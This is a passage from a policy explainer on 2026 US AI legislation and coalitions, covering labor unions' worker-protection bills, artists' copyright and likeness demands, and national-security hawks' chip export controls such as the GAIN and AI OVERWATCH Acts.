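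The group launched publicly on March 23, 2026, three days after the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws. It planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising. Its policy council drew members from nine organisations, including the Institute for Family Studies, the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, according to *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026). Some early reports wrongly listed the Heritage Foundation as a member.

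At the launch Kelly sounded like an opponent of preemption, attacking technology companies for trying to write the rules in Washington "while eliminating state protections" (Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*). But the slogan had always been compatible with a deal. In January Estes had suggested that conservatives could unite behind Blackburn's bill, which would create a single federal rulebook. In April Kelly told The Daily Signal that the White House framework was "an excellent start". By June White House officials were talking to two of the organisations on the Alliance's council about trading child-safety laws for preemption.

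The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, came closer to meeting the Alliance's condition. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but exempt state laws that protect minors. The Alliance seems to have taken no public position on that clause in July, so there is no firm evidence that it had changed its mind since March. Accepting the clause would not have contradicted its slogan, at least on children, but it would have meant giving up the main parts of a law like HB 286, which many AI safety advocates would have seen as a defection.

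Gage's guide of November 6 suggests that the Alliance may have moved further. It lists the group as a conservative ally of Leading the Future, a network of industry-funded super PACs (which can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants one federal law in place of state laws. If Gage is right, this is a striking change for an organisation that began by promising to oppose the industry's political spending. However, two groups can support the same candidates without agreeing on every clause of a bill. The Alliance also does not speak for all its members on preemption. The Institute for Family Studies, which sits on its policy council, was still asking the Senate in September to let states pass stricter laws.

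## What do labor unions want from AI bills, and where do they split?

Labor unions mostly want rules for employers that use AI, while frontier safety bills regulate the companies that train it. Unions have therefore pursued most of their demands in separate bills, with considerable success in California. They readily work with AI safety groups to defend state laws, but they disagree among themselves about data centres.

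### What unions ask for

The AFL-CIO, whose 65 unions have nearly 15 million members, set out eight priorities in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The first is that employers should bargain collectively with unions over new technology and that, if AI then eliminates jobs, workers should get advance notice, income support, retraining and help finding other work.

The AFL-CIO also wants limits on automated management. It says employers should have to tell workers what data they collect about them and get their consent. A person should review automated decisions, and workers should be able to appeal those about pay, schedules, discipline, hiring and firing. In safety-critical jobs, workers should be free to overrule the software, as a nurse might when a program rates a patient as healthier than he looks. The federation worries that employers will use AI to stop workers from organising, for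 instance with systems that alert managers when someone says the word "union".

Individual unions have narrower aims. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, want a human operator in every heavy autonomous truck. CWA, the communications workers' union, wants contract terms that protect its members from faster work, lower pay and losing work to AI. Actors and writers want control over copies of their work and likenesses.

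Three of the AFL-CIO's requests come close to what AI safety groups want: testing AI systems before and during use, making companies liable for harm, and protecting whistleblowers. But the harms it describes are mostly discrimination, injury, stress and lost jobs. It doesn't mention AI-designed weapons or a loss of human control over AI.

In spring 2026, 40 organisations asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The signatories of the letter, the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), include the AFL-CIO, SEIU, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and several other unions. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI also signed, and the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter went to Congress.

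The letter's signers wanted federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling". They praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labour-market data, but did not specify what the federal floor should contain. They did not mention human review, notice of layoffs or bargaining rights. They were most exact about preemption, and probably agreed on it most.

### Why these demands seldom appear in frontier bills

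A rule on automated firing has to cover all employers, including a warehouse that buys scheduling software from a small firm. Adding such a rule to a frontier AI bill would create many more opponents. Most businesses have no reason to fight an audit requirement for a handful of AI companies, but they would fight limits on how they manage their own staff. State legislators can do little about bargaining anyway, because federal law governs it in most private firms. And unions in a state like California have enough influence to pass their own bills, so they don't need to add their demands to someone else's.

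Whistleblower protection is the main exception. Employees of a frontier developer may be the first to learn of a danger, so protecting them helps both the workers and the public. SB 53 protects these employees, but the AFL-CIO wants protection for any worker, public or private, who reports harm or misuse of AI. SB 53 would not protect, for example, a nurse who reported that her hospital's software was sending sick patients home.

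### California's worker bills

State senator Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, wrote the best-known worker bill, the "No Robo Bosses" Act. His first version, SB 7, would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. It would also have banned tools that predict workers' behaviour, emotional states and personality (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, saying he shared McNerney's concerns but found the rules too broad (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025).

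The unions came back in 2026 with their demands spread over several bills. The new No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, focused on firing and discipline. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), posted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, explains that when software is the main evaluator, a person must review and corroborate its decision. Workers have a right to know that their employer used AI and can ask to see the data behind the decision. A ban on inferring workers' emotions went into a separate bill, AB 1883. Splitting the demands gave Newsom less reason to call any single bill too broad, and meant he could reject one without the unions losing the rest.

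The Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on September 30, along with four other bills listed by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

| Demand | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of firing and discipline | SB 7, then SB 947 | Vetoed in 2025; narrower version signed in 2026 |
| Notice of layoffs caused by AI | SB 951 | Signed in 2026 |
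| Limits on surveillance | AB 1331, on workplace bathrooms; AB 1883, on emotions and neural data | Both signed in 2026 |
| Human judgement in health care | AB 1979, which keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions | Signed in 2026 |
| A human operator in autonomous trucks | Bills in 2023 and 2024 | Both vetoed |
| Protection for whistleblowers | SB 53 | Signed in 2025, for frontier developers' employees |

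Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions pressed him to sign, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. Union leaders had told Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. That leverage, which AI safety groups lack, may explain the difference from 2025 better than the redrafting does.

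SB 947 lets an employer automate a job but not leave the decision to fire someone to a program. SB 951 requires an employer to disclose AI's part in a mass layoff but doesn't forbid the layoff. Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that progress often comes from technologies that replace workers, as happened to elevator operators. That is a serious argument against trying to preserve particular jobs, but it has little force against either bill.

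Atkinson's argument applies more directly to trucks. In 2023 the Teamsters sponsored a bill that would have required human safety drivers in heavy autonomous trucks for at least five years. Highway safety advocates supported it, while driverless-vehicle companies and business groups opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought existing regulation was sufficient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024. A third, AB 33, would require a human operator in vehicles delivering commercial goods. It passed the Assembly in May 2025 and was in a Senate committee that August, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

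California was the only state to prohibit large self-driving vehicles until April 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules allowing them. The Teamsters sued in August, calling the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of jobs (DiFeliciantonio, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, 2026). R Street Institute replied in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) that the union had grown by adapting to new technology and was now obstructing it.

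Requiring a driver would remove much of the saving that makes a driverless truck worth buying, so companies had far more reason to fight these bills than to fight a rule on reviewing dismissals. Newsom has signed some laws that reserve work for people, including two in September 2026. One requires public school employees to be human, and the other gives customers the right to reach a human representative within 15 minutes. Neither law hindered an industry that his administration was trying to help grow.

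### The split over data centres

Data centres divide unions because some members build them and others fear what companies will run in them. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) and statements by the unions themselves show a wide range of positions in mid-2026:

| Union | Position |
|---|---|
| North America's Building Trades Unions | Promotes construction and has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft |
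| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | Opposes a ban on construction; wants strong labour standards instead |
| American Federation of Teachers | Wants safeguards, but does not support a ban |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Wants a slowdown, but has not formally endorsed a ban |
| National Nurses United | Endorses a ban until Congress passes safeguards |
| American Association of University Professors | Endorses the same ban, although it is affiliated with the AFT |

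The building trades have the most immediate interest. Their members depend on the union to find them work and may be unemployed between projects. The unions help companies win over suspicious communities by speaking at council meetings and talking to local lawmakers. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) describes the unions as intertwined with some of the world's richest companies.

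They have used this influence to help defeat data-centre bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, and Virginia's building trades council has defended tax incentives for the industry. By contrast, AFSCME, the largest union of public employees, criticizes data centres in its resolution *Data Centers* for their demand for water, their effect on electricity costs, and the state and local subsidies they receive.

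At its convention in June, the AFL-CIO adopted a resolution that most of its members could accept. It called for union labour to build the data centres, technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs, and workers to have more protection from AI. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, thought this fell short because it treated AI as something to react to. The compromise supported construction work for builders and promised nurses regulation, but it did not settle what the federation would do if those goals conflicted.

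### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. The bill would block new data centres and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passes national safeguards. It would not restrict state AI laws.

According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the safeguards would have to ensure that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in its economic gains, and that it does not raise utility prices or harm communities or the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections.

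The proposal should appeal to AI safety advocates in some ways. Frontier models need enormous computing power, so fewer data centres would probably slow progress, and Sanders spoke at length about the danger to human survival. But Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticises the bill for not defining "safe" or "effective" and for using one blunt measure against many separate problems. It also says developers might move to countries with weaker rules. The export ban would delay such a move, but the sponsors offered no route to an international treaty.

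Transformer also doubted that catastrophic risk would stay on such a coalition's agenda. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for harms such as deepfakes and higher electricity bills, much as the Teamsters used it for jobs. Labor and environmental groups have more members and lobbyists than AI safety groups, so their demands would probably come first in any bargain. Congress might then end the moratorium with a law that lowered electricity bills and protected workers but did little about dangerous models.

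Endorsing the moratorium bill would also have a more immediate drawback. The electrical workers' union has told its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any such ban. Those members have no obvious reason to oppose audits of frontier models. An AI safety group that supports the moratorium wins over the nurses and the professors, who might have backed audits anyway, but makes the electricians its opponents.

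Still, Transformer acknowledged that popular anger at AI might be the only way to get strong safety rules through Congress. The moratorium had almost no chance of becoming law, so it was mainly useful for gathering supporters. Its vague conditions matter less for that purpose, but an AI safety group would still need to persuade those supporters to care about the provisions it wants in the eventual bill.

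### Agreements with companies

Unlike most of their allies, unions can negotiate directly with companies. On September 9, 2026, the AFT, its New York City affiliate the United Federation of Teachers, and Microsoft announced a 30-page agreement on AI in schools. Microsoft may not use student or teacher data to train AI models, except for some safety-related data, and may not sell student or teacher data for advertising. It must report data breaches within 72 hours and may not offer students AI companions.

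AFT explained that school districts can put the terms into their contracts with Microsoft, then cancel those contracts and seek damages if the company breaks the terms. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, dismissed anything less than enforceable terms as "a wish list". In November, AFT (2026) announced that Anthropic had also signed a binding agreement.

*Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that, under the agreement, the company may still use anonymised data about how people use its tools to "improve products". Researchers have shown that AI models can often identify people from anonymised records. The terms bind only companies that sign, and each district has to enforce its own contract, perhaps against a supplier it cannot easily replace.

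Fairplay's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026) welcomed the privacy terms but warned that the deal might "hoodwink policymakers" into thinking that schools did not need legislation. So far the union has continued to support legislation, and Weingarten told Fortune (2026) that she still wanted safeguards in law and saw the agreement as a first step. The AFT had also accepted money from AI companies before the deal. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are paying for a $23 million training academy for teachers, but in May 2026 Weingarten called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools.

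For most workplace demands, agreements like this can only supplement legislation. Outside construction, about 6 per cent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so few could rely on a union to negotiate protection from automated firing. Unlike state AI laws, contracts would probably stay in force if a federal law preempted state rules. They are unlikely to help with catastrophic risk, because a school district can refuse to buy a chatbot but has no say over what its developer trains next.

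### Are unions regular partners of AI safety groups?

Unions have been dependable allies against preemption and have occasionally supported frontier bills. Several California unions backed both SB 1047 and SB 53, but others had designed those bills, and unions sponsored their own worker bills separately.

AI safety groups have given unions more support in Congress than they have received. Three of them signed labor's letter in the spring, but no union signed the September letter asking for compulsory audits of frontier models. Of the 42 organisations on the first letter, only those three and the consumer group Public Citizen also signed the second. Weingarten did agree to speak at the Future of Life Institute's assembly that same week, and told Curi that politicians should "make safety as important as innovation". She gave the Microsoft agreement as an example of a solution.

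A broader whistleblower clause might get unions more involved in frontier bills. It could cover contractors, as well as employees at other companies who discover that an AI system is dangerous. Unions already want this, and it would help regulators learn about failures that a developer had missed or hidden. However, some employers that frontier bills do not yet regulate would oppose it.

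## What do artists and copyright holders want from AI bills?

Artists and copyright holders make three demands that people often treat as one: control over copies of their voices and faces, consent or payment when companies train models on their work, and disclosure of what the training data contains. Control over voices and faces has by far the widest support, even among AI companies. The creative industries are divided on the other two. None of the three has much to do with catastrophic risk.

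Suppose an AI company copies a singer's albums to train a music model. Her claim to payment depends on copyright, and she can't make it until she learns that the company used her albums. If a customer then uses the model to generate a new song in her voice, copyright probably won't help because the customer hasn't copied any recording, so she needs a separate right in her voice.

### Voice and likeness

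Tennessee legislators passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 without a dissenting vote. State law already let people control the commercial use of their names and images. The act added voices, and made companies liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to imitate people without permission. The music industry led the campaign for the act, which also gave record labels the right to sue on behalf of artists who record exclusively for them.

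The federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the country a property right in their voice and likeness, which they could license. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18. People who distributed an unauthorised replica and platforms that knowingly hosted one would be liable. The bill would preempt only future state laws on replicas, so the ELVIS Act would presumably survive.

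The NO FAKES Act's endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO, the three largest record companies, Disney, OpenAI, YouTube and TikTok. Most of them get something specific from the bill. Performers get limits on what they can sign away. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a licence must be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years during the person's life. Platforms can avoid liability by promptly removing a replica, according to the record labels' association, which supports the bill (RIAA, 2026). AI developers get a national rule that does not stop them from training on anyone's recordings.

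Film studios needed exemptions because they make films about real people. Tubefilter (2025) reports that the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large studios, had doubted whether the bill respected free speech. The Hollywood Reporter says the association had supported the 2024 version. Both accounts may be right if the exemptions changed the association's position. It now cites the exemptions as a reason to pass the bill.

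The Electronic Frontier Foundation still opposes the NO FAKES Act. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of dealing with the real privacy harms of replicas. The sponsors answered some of this criticism in May by letting users contest a removal. But according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a user who does so must sign before a notary, swear a statement under penalty of perjury, give an address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Even then, the platform must wait at least 14 days before restoring the material. These requirements would probably deter someone who posts an anonymous parody of a politician from contesting its removal.

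Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on free-speech grounds on September 30, when Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can prevent. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he had voted for the bill in committee but worried about satire and the AI images President Trump shares. He had blocked an AI safety bill the same way a day earlier. Chris Coons, the Democrat who leads the bill with Blackburn, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

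### Consent and payment for training

Thousands of artists, including members of ABBA, Radiohead and The Cure, signed a letter in October 2024 against training AI on creative work without a license, according to Fortune's *AI sparks backlash from ABBA, Radiohead, and The Cure* (2024). In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who later pressed for federal testing of AI systems, introduced the strictest federal bill on such training. Their AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would bar companies from training on copyrighted work without consent and let copyright owners sue, according to Axios (2025). The Authors Guild welcomed the bill.

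American courts have not settled whether companies already need permission. Copyright law allows "fair use", which judges assess partly by the purpose of the copying and partly by its effect on the market for the original. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a state bill, found only three trial-court rulings on the question:

- In a case against Anthropic, a judge held that training on books was fair use but downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each book covered.
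- A judge ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no real evidence of harm to their market, but thought that authors with better evidence would often win.
- A third judge rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used a legal publisher's summaries to build a rival research tool. Ross appealed.

Each side can therefore hope to do better in court than in Congress. The Trump administration's March 2026 framework favoured leaving the question to judges, and the Motion Picture Association (2026) praised that position.

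States can do little to get artists paid for AI training, because only federal law governs the rights to copy and sell creative work. A state can protect a person's voice or require disclosure, but a state law making companies pay for training would probably fail in court. Artists therefore need Congress more than child-safety groups do, and have more reason to consider a bargain there.

### Disclosure of training data

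Disclosure looks like the easiest demand to grant because it doesn't prohibit anything. The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would require companies to notify the federal Register of Copyrights of the copyrighted works they used to build generative models. More than 25 groups praised the bill in *WHAT THEY'RE SAYING* (2026), from Schiff's office, but many regarded it as a start. The Music Artists Coalition described disclosure as groundwork for the consent and compensation rules it would "continue fighting for", and the Authors Guild wanted writers to be able to find their work and "demand a license". The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena training records (Publishers Weekly, 2025).

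California's AB 412 shows how hard even this demand is to pass. Its author was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote the children's chatbot bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, and SAG-AFTRA was a sponsor. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the 2025 bill required developers to document every registered work in their data. They could then publish this documentation or disclose it to owners on request. By June 2026 the bill had changed so that an artist would send a developer a work's registration number, and the developer would have 30 days to search its records and list any matches. Each day of delay would count as a violation costing the developer at least $1,000.

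The Concept Art Association, another sponsor, argued that thousands of illustrators had found all their work in training data, used without permission or pay. An artist who suspects this has to file an expensive lawsuit to find out. Opponents called the searches impractical and feared they would expose trade secrets. They also warned that anyone who had commented on a web page might claim to own a copyrighted work. The last objection was weak, because the bill covered only works registered or indexed with the Copyright Office. That limit would also have excluded many individual artists, who often don't register their work.

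Bauer-Kahan agreed to give developers 30 days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit. The bill had passed the Assembly 45 to 16, but a Senate committee shelved it on August 13, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025).

AI companies had good reason to oppose having to list the copyrighted works in their training data, because the list would identify people who could sue them. Publishing a safety plan creates no comparable risk. Anthropic's copyright settlement was 1,500 times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53.

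### Where their interests part

Performers and studios agree on NO FAKES but bargain against each other over almost everything else. Actors want less AI in films, while studios mainly want to stop other companies from using their films. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said in March that collective bargaining had been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. Bloomberg Government's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026) described the union's plan to make synthetic performers more expensive for the studios.

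The actors', writers' and directors' unions all endorsed the CLEAR Act, but the Motion Picture Association did not. mxdwn attributes this to disagreement among studios and to the industry's position that existing copyright law is enough. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing the image generator Midjourney under that law. The association's members also include Amazon's film studio, whose parent company trains AI models, so a common position on training would be awkward.

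Large rights holders can get paid without a new law. Universal Music sued the song generator Udio, then settled in October 2025 and agreed to license its recordings for a new service. A session guitarist's share of such a payment depends on their contract. A freelance illustrator's catalogue is too small to bargain with, and the illustrator can't afford a test case. Disclosure therefore matters most to people with the least money to lobby for it. AB 412's registered supporters were mostly small guilds, unions and local Democratic clubs, along with more than 23,000 individuals. They included no major record company or studio.

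Some consumer and digital-rights groups side with the developers on this issue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Creative Commons and Public Knowledge opposed AB 412. Public Knowledge also signed the September 2026 letter asking the Senate for mandatory audits of frontier models, so an AI safety group that took up the artists' demand would be opposing an existing ally.

### Britain's Data (Use and Access) Bill

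In Britain, Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords without a party, led the fight over copyright. She campaigns for children's online safety and is best known for her work on rules to protect their data. In January 2025 she led amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill that would have made AI companies follow British copyright law when they collected material and disclose what they had taken. The government, by contrast, was consulting on an exception that would let companies train on published work unless its owner opted out.

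The Lords passed the amendments by 145 votes to 126, and the government removed them in the House of Commons. On May 12 the Lords voted 272 to 125 for a new version that dealt with transparency, which the Commons rejected by 297 to 168. On May 19 the Lords backed another version by 289 to 118, and the Commons rejected that too, by 195 to 124. The Lords voted for the idea twice more in early June before giving way.

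Ministers replied that they wanted to finish the consultation and deal with copyright as a whole, instead of settling one part of it in a data bill. This was reasonable, but it gave artists no assurance that a law would follow. Ministers also invoked financial privilege, the elected chamber's right to decide on public spending, because a regulator would need money to enforce the duty.

The final act, which became law that June, places no new copyright duties on AI companies. It requires ministers to assess the economic effects of their options and to report on transparency, licensing and enforcement, both within nine months. It also strengthens the protection of children's data, Kidron's other cause, which threatened AI companies less. Paul McCartney, Elton John and hundreds of other well-known supporters had helped her win repeatedly in the Lords, where no party has a majority, but they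 could not overcome the government's large majority in the Commons.

### Support for rules on catastrophic risk

SAG-AFTRA's 2024 letter supporting SB 1047 is still the most direct help an artists' organisation has given a frontier bill. The union was not among the supporters of SB 53 a year later. AI safety groups have done little for artists' bills either, since none of the eight that signed the September letter appears among AB 412's supporters.

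Some individual artists have gone further by signing a statement that calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute published it in October 2025, and it soon had almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Kate Bush, Stephen Fry, Grimes and Natasha Lyonne. Bush had also contributed to a silent album protesting the British government's copyright plans, so some artists evidently support both causes.

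The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who later supported Utah's HB 286, explained in a comment reprinted by PC Gamer why he had signed the statement. He wanted AI that could cure diseases and strengthen national security, but asked whether it also had to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and sell advertising. These objections are to products already on sale, and a company could address them all and still build the system the statement would prohibit.

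SAG-AFTRA also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose preamble puts "creators" first among the people AI might replace. But the union did not sign the September letter on audits, and there is little sign that any artists' organisation has testified for a frontier bill since SB 1047.

### What would buy each group off

Likeness protection has by far the broadest alliance, but it ties artists to OpenAI and YouTube at least as closely as to AI safety groups. Individual artists are probably more committed to the demand for payment, which they have kept pressing through years of defeats. Frontier safety has the weakest alliance of the three issues.

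| Group | Core demand | Offer most likely to satisfy it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Film studios | Control of their films and characters, with freedom to use AI themselves | NO FAKES with its exemptions, and training left to the courts |
| Record labels and music publishers | Paid licences | NO FAKES and good licensing deals |
| Performers' unions | Consent to replicas, and a share of the income | NO FAKES and strong contracts with studios |
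| Authors, illustrators and photographers | Consent and payment for training | A licensing scheme that pays individuals |

The White House made the smallest of these offers in June 2026, when it included NO FAKES in its proposed trade for preemption. It had some reason to think this might work. In March, SAG-AFTRA had welcomed the administration's framework for its "strong protections for human creativity", according to *Hollywood union praises Trump's AI policy as 'protections for human creativity'* (Kornick, 2026), even though the framework asked Congress to override state AI laws. But performers may be harder to win over than this suggests, since SAG-AFTRA kept campaigning for SB 1047 after Newsom had signed the two likeness bills it wanted.

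Musicians' groups helped defeat the 2025 moratorium partly because its exemption for likeness laws was unreliable. A federal likeness law would remove that worry. Authors and illustrators would still have a grievance, but state frontier laws don't address it, so these groups would have little reason of their own to defend those laws.

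## What do national-security hawks support, and what do they oppose?

National-security hawks have backed limits on selling AI chips to China much more consistently than rules for American AI companies. Hawks and AI safety advocates campaigned together for a chip bill in 2025 and lost, but by December 2026 Congress was close to passing stronger chip bills. A bill to require federal testing of AI models has had different sponsors and has not received a vote.

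### Who the hawks are

Hawks' main worry about AI is China. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has led the Senate's work on chip exports. An article reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2025) calls him "one of the leading China hawks in Congress". Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, also Republicans, have sponsored chip bills with him.

Former officials supply many of the arguments. FDD Action, which lobbies for a tough foreign policy, quotes Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, in its endorsement *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Pottinger told a House committee that AI would determine whether America and its allies or "an axis of totalitarian regimes" could lead in almost every technology. The AI Policy Network is harder to classify. Its lobbyist Mark Beall used to work on AI at the Pentagon, but the group is also concerned about people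 losing control of very capable AI.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, works with the hawks partly for economic reasons. She expects China to copy American chips and put American companies out of business.

Hawks' support for what AI safety advocates want varies a great deal:

| Proposal | Hawks' record |
|---|---|
| Chip controls | Strong support, with several bills since 2025 |
| Security of AI models | Some support; Banks co-leads a bill to help companies share information about threats |
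| Compulsory testing | Little so far; none of the senators who introduced the main chip bills joined in introducing the testing bill |
| Broad liability | No common position |
| A pause in development | No visible support, and many statements about winning a race |
| Limits on military use | None in the chip bills or the testing bill |

Security should be the easiest subject for hawks after chips. In July 2026 Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff led the CATS Act, which would relax antitrust law so that AI companies could warn one another of threats. Google endorsed the bill and also welcomed the chance to collaborate on standards (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). This change would not oblige any company to protect its models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

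National-security hawks fairly clearly want the armed forces to use AI. According to Lawfare, the defence law of December 2025 repeatedly stresses the importance of doing so. An AI safety group that asked for limits on autonomous weapons in a frontier AI bill would probably put off hawks it could otherwise recruit.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. To get an export licence, a company would have had to certify that Americans had priority. The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025), the separate version of the bill, had three Republican sponsors (Banks, Cotton and Dave McCormick) and three Democratic ones (Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons).

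Companies took both sides. Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) and Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) together give this picture:

| Position | Companies | Others |
|---|---|---|
| For | Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Against | Nvidia | The Semiconductor Industry Association |
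| None taken | Meta, Google | |

Microsoft and Amazon buy huge numbers of chips, so they would have gained from getting priority over their Chinese rivals. Their support for that priority is weak evidence of how they want Congress to regulate AI models. Microsoft also appears on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*, along with Meta and Andreessen Horowitz.

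In September 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and the conservative think tank American Compass sent a joint letter to Senate leaders. They argued that if Nvidia was right that chips were plentiful, it could quickly satisfy American buyers and then export the rest. But in late 2024, customers had booked Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell, about 12 months ahead, and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors that "everything's sold out".

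That was a clever answer to Nvidia, but it exposed a weakness in GAIN as a security measure. The bill would have stopped keeping chips out of China once supply caught up with American demand. The letter also did not mention AI-designed weapons or loss of control. An AI safety group was using its partners' arguments, as in the fight over the moratorium on state laws.

Some people who wanted America to stay ahead of China opposed GAIN. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the security think tank CSIS, objected that the bill would cover even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* also argued that the bill could weaken the American lead. At the White House, David Sacks wanted American chips to dominate world markets, and the administration feared that GAIN would conflict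 with its recent deals on sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

### Why Congress left GAIN out

The Senate passed GAIN on October 9, 2025, as part of the annual defence bill. The House version did not include it, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025) reported in November that the White House's legislative office had joined Sacks's campaign against the measure and that officials were calling lawmakers, including House majority leader Steve Scalise. In *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* (2025), the security writer Ryan Fedasiuk called this one of the administration's "more baffling policy reversals".

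Huang came to Washington on December 3, and lawmakers left GAIN out that week. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes a contest that pitted "China hawks and AI safety advocates" against Nvidia and its industry allies. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

White House opposition is the most likely reason GAIN fared worse than the FIGHT China Act, which would restrict American investment in Chinese technology. Both measures were in the Senate version but not the House bill, yet Nextgov/FCW's sources expected the FIGHT China Act to survive, so GAIN's absence from the House bill does not explain the result by itself. Nvidia's influence is harder to measure, because the company and the White House wanted the same outcome.

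The White House failed to get preemption of state AI laws into the same defence bill, so it could not dictate the bill's contents. Stopping GAIN was easier because only one chamber's negotiators had to refuse it, whereas preemption needed agreement from both.

### The chip bills of 2026

Banks tried again on April 30, 2026, with the AI OVERWATCH Act. Warren and Cotton returned as original sponsors, so the core partnership survived GAIN's defeat. Schumer, McCormick and Coons did not return, but Ricketts joined, as did Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It is less clear whether Microsoft and Amazon campaigned for the new bill as they had for GAIN.

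OVERWATCH had a better chance with the White House because it would codify President Trump's existing ban on selling the most powerful chips to China. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a reprint of the senator's release, claims that the administration had already put GAIN's core principles into its January rule on the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip. OVERWATCH also kept part of GAIN by requiring the Commerce Department to certify, before approving exports of less advanced chips to China, that they would not reduce American supply.

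By July, OVERWATCH and two other measures were on their way into the 2027 defence bill, and Beijing was protesting, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the versions on the table in early December:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, which McCormick wanted.
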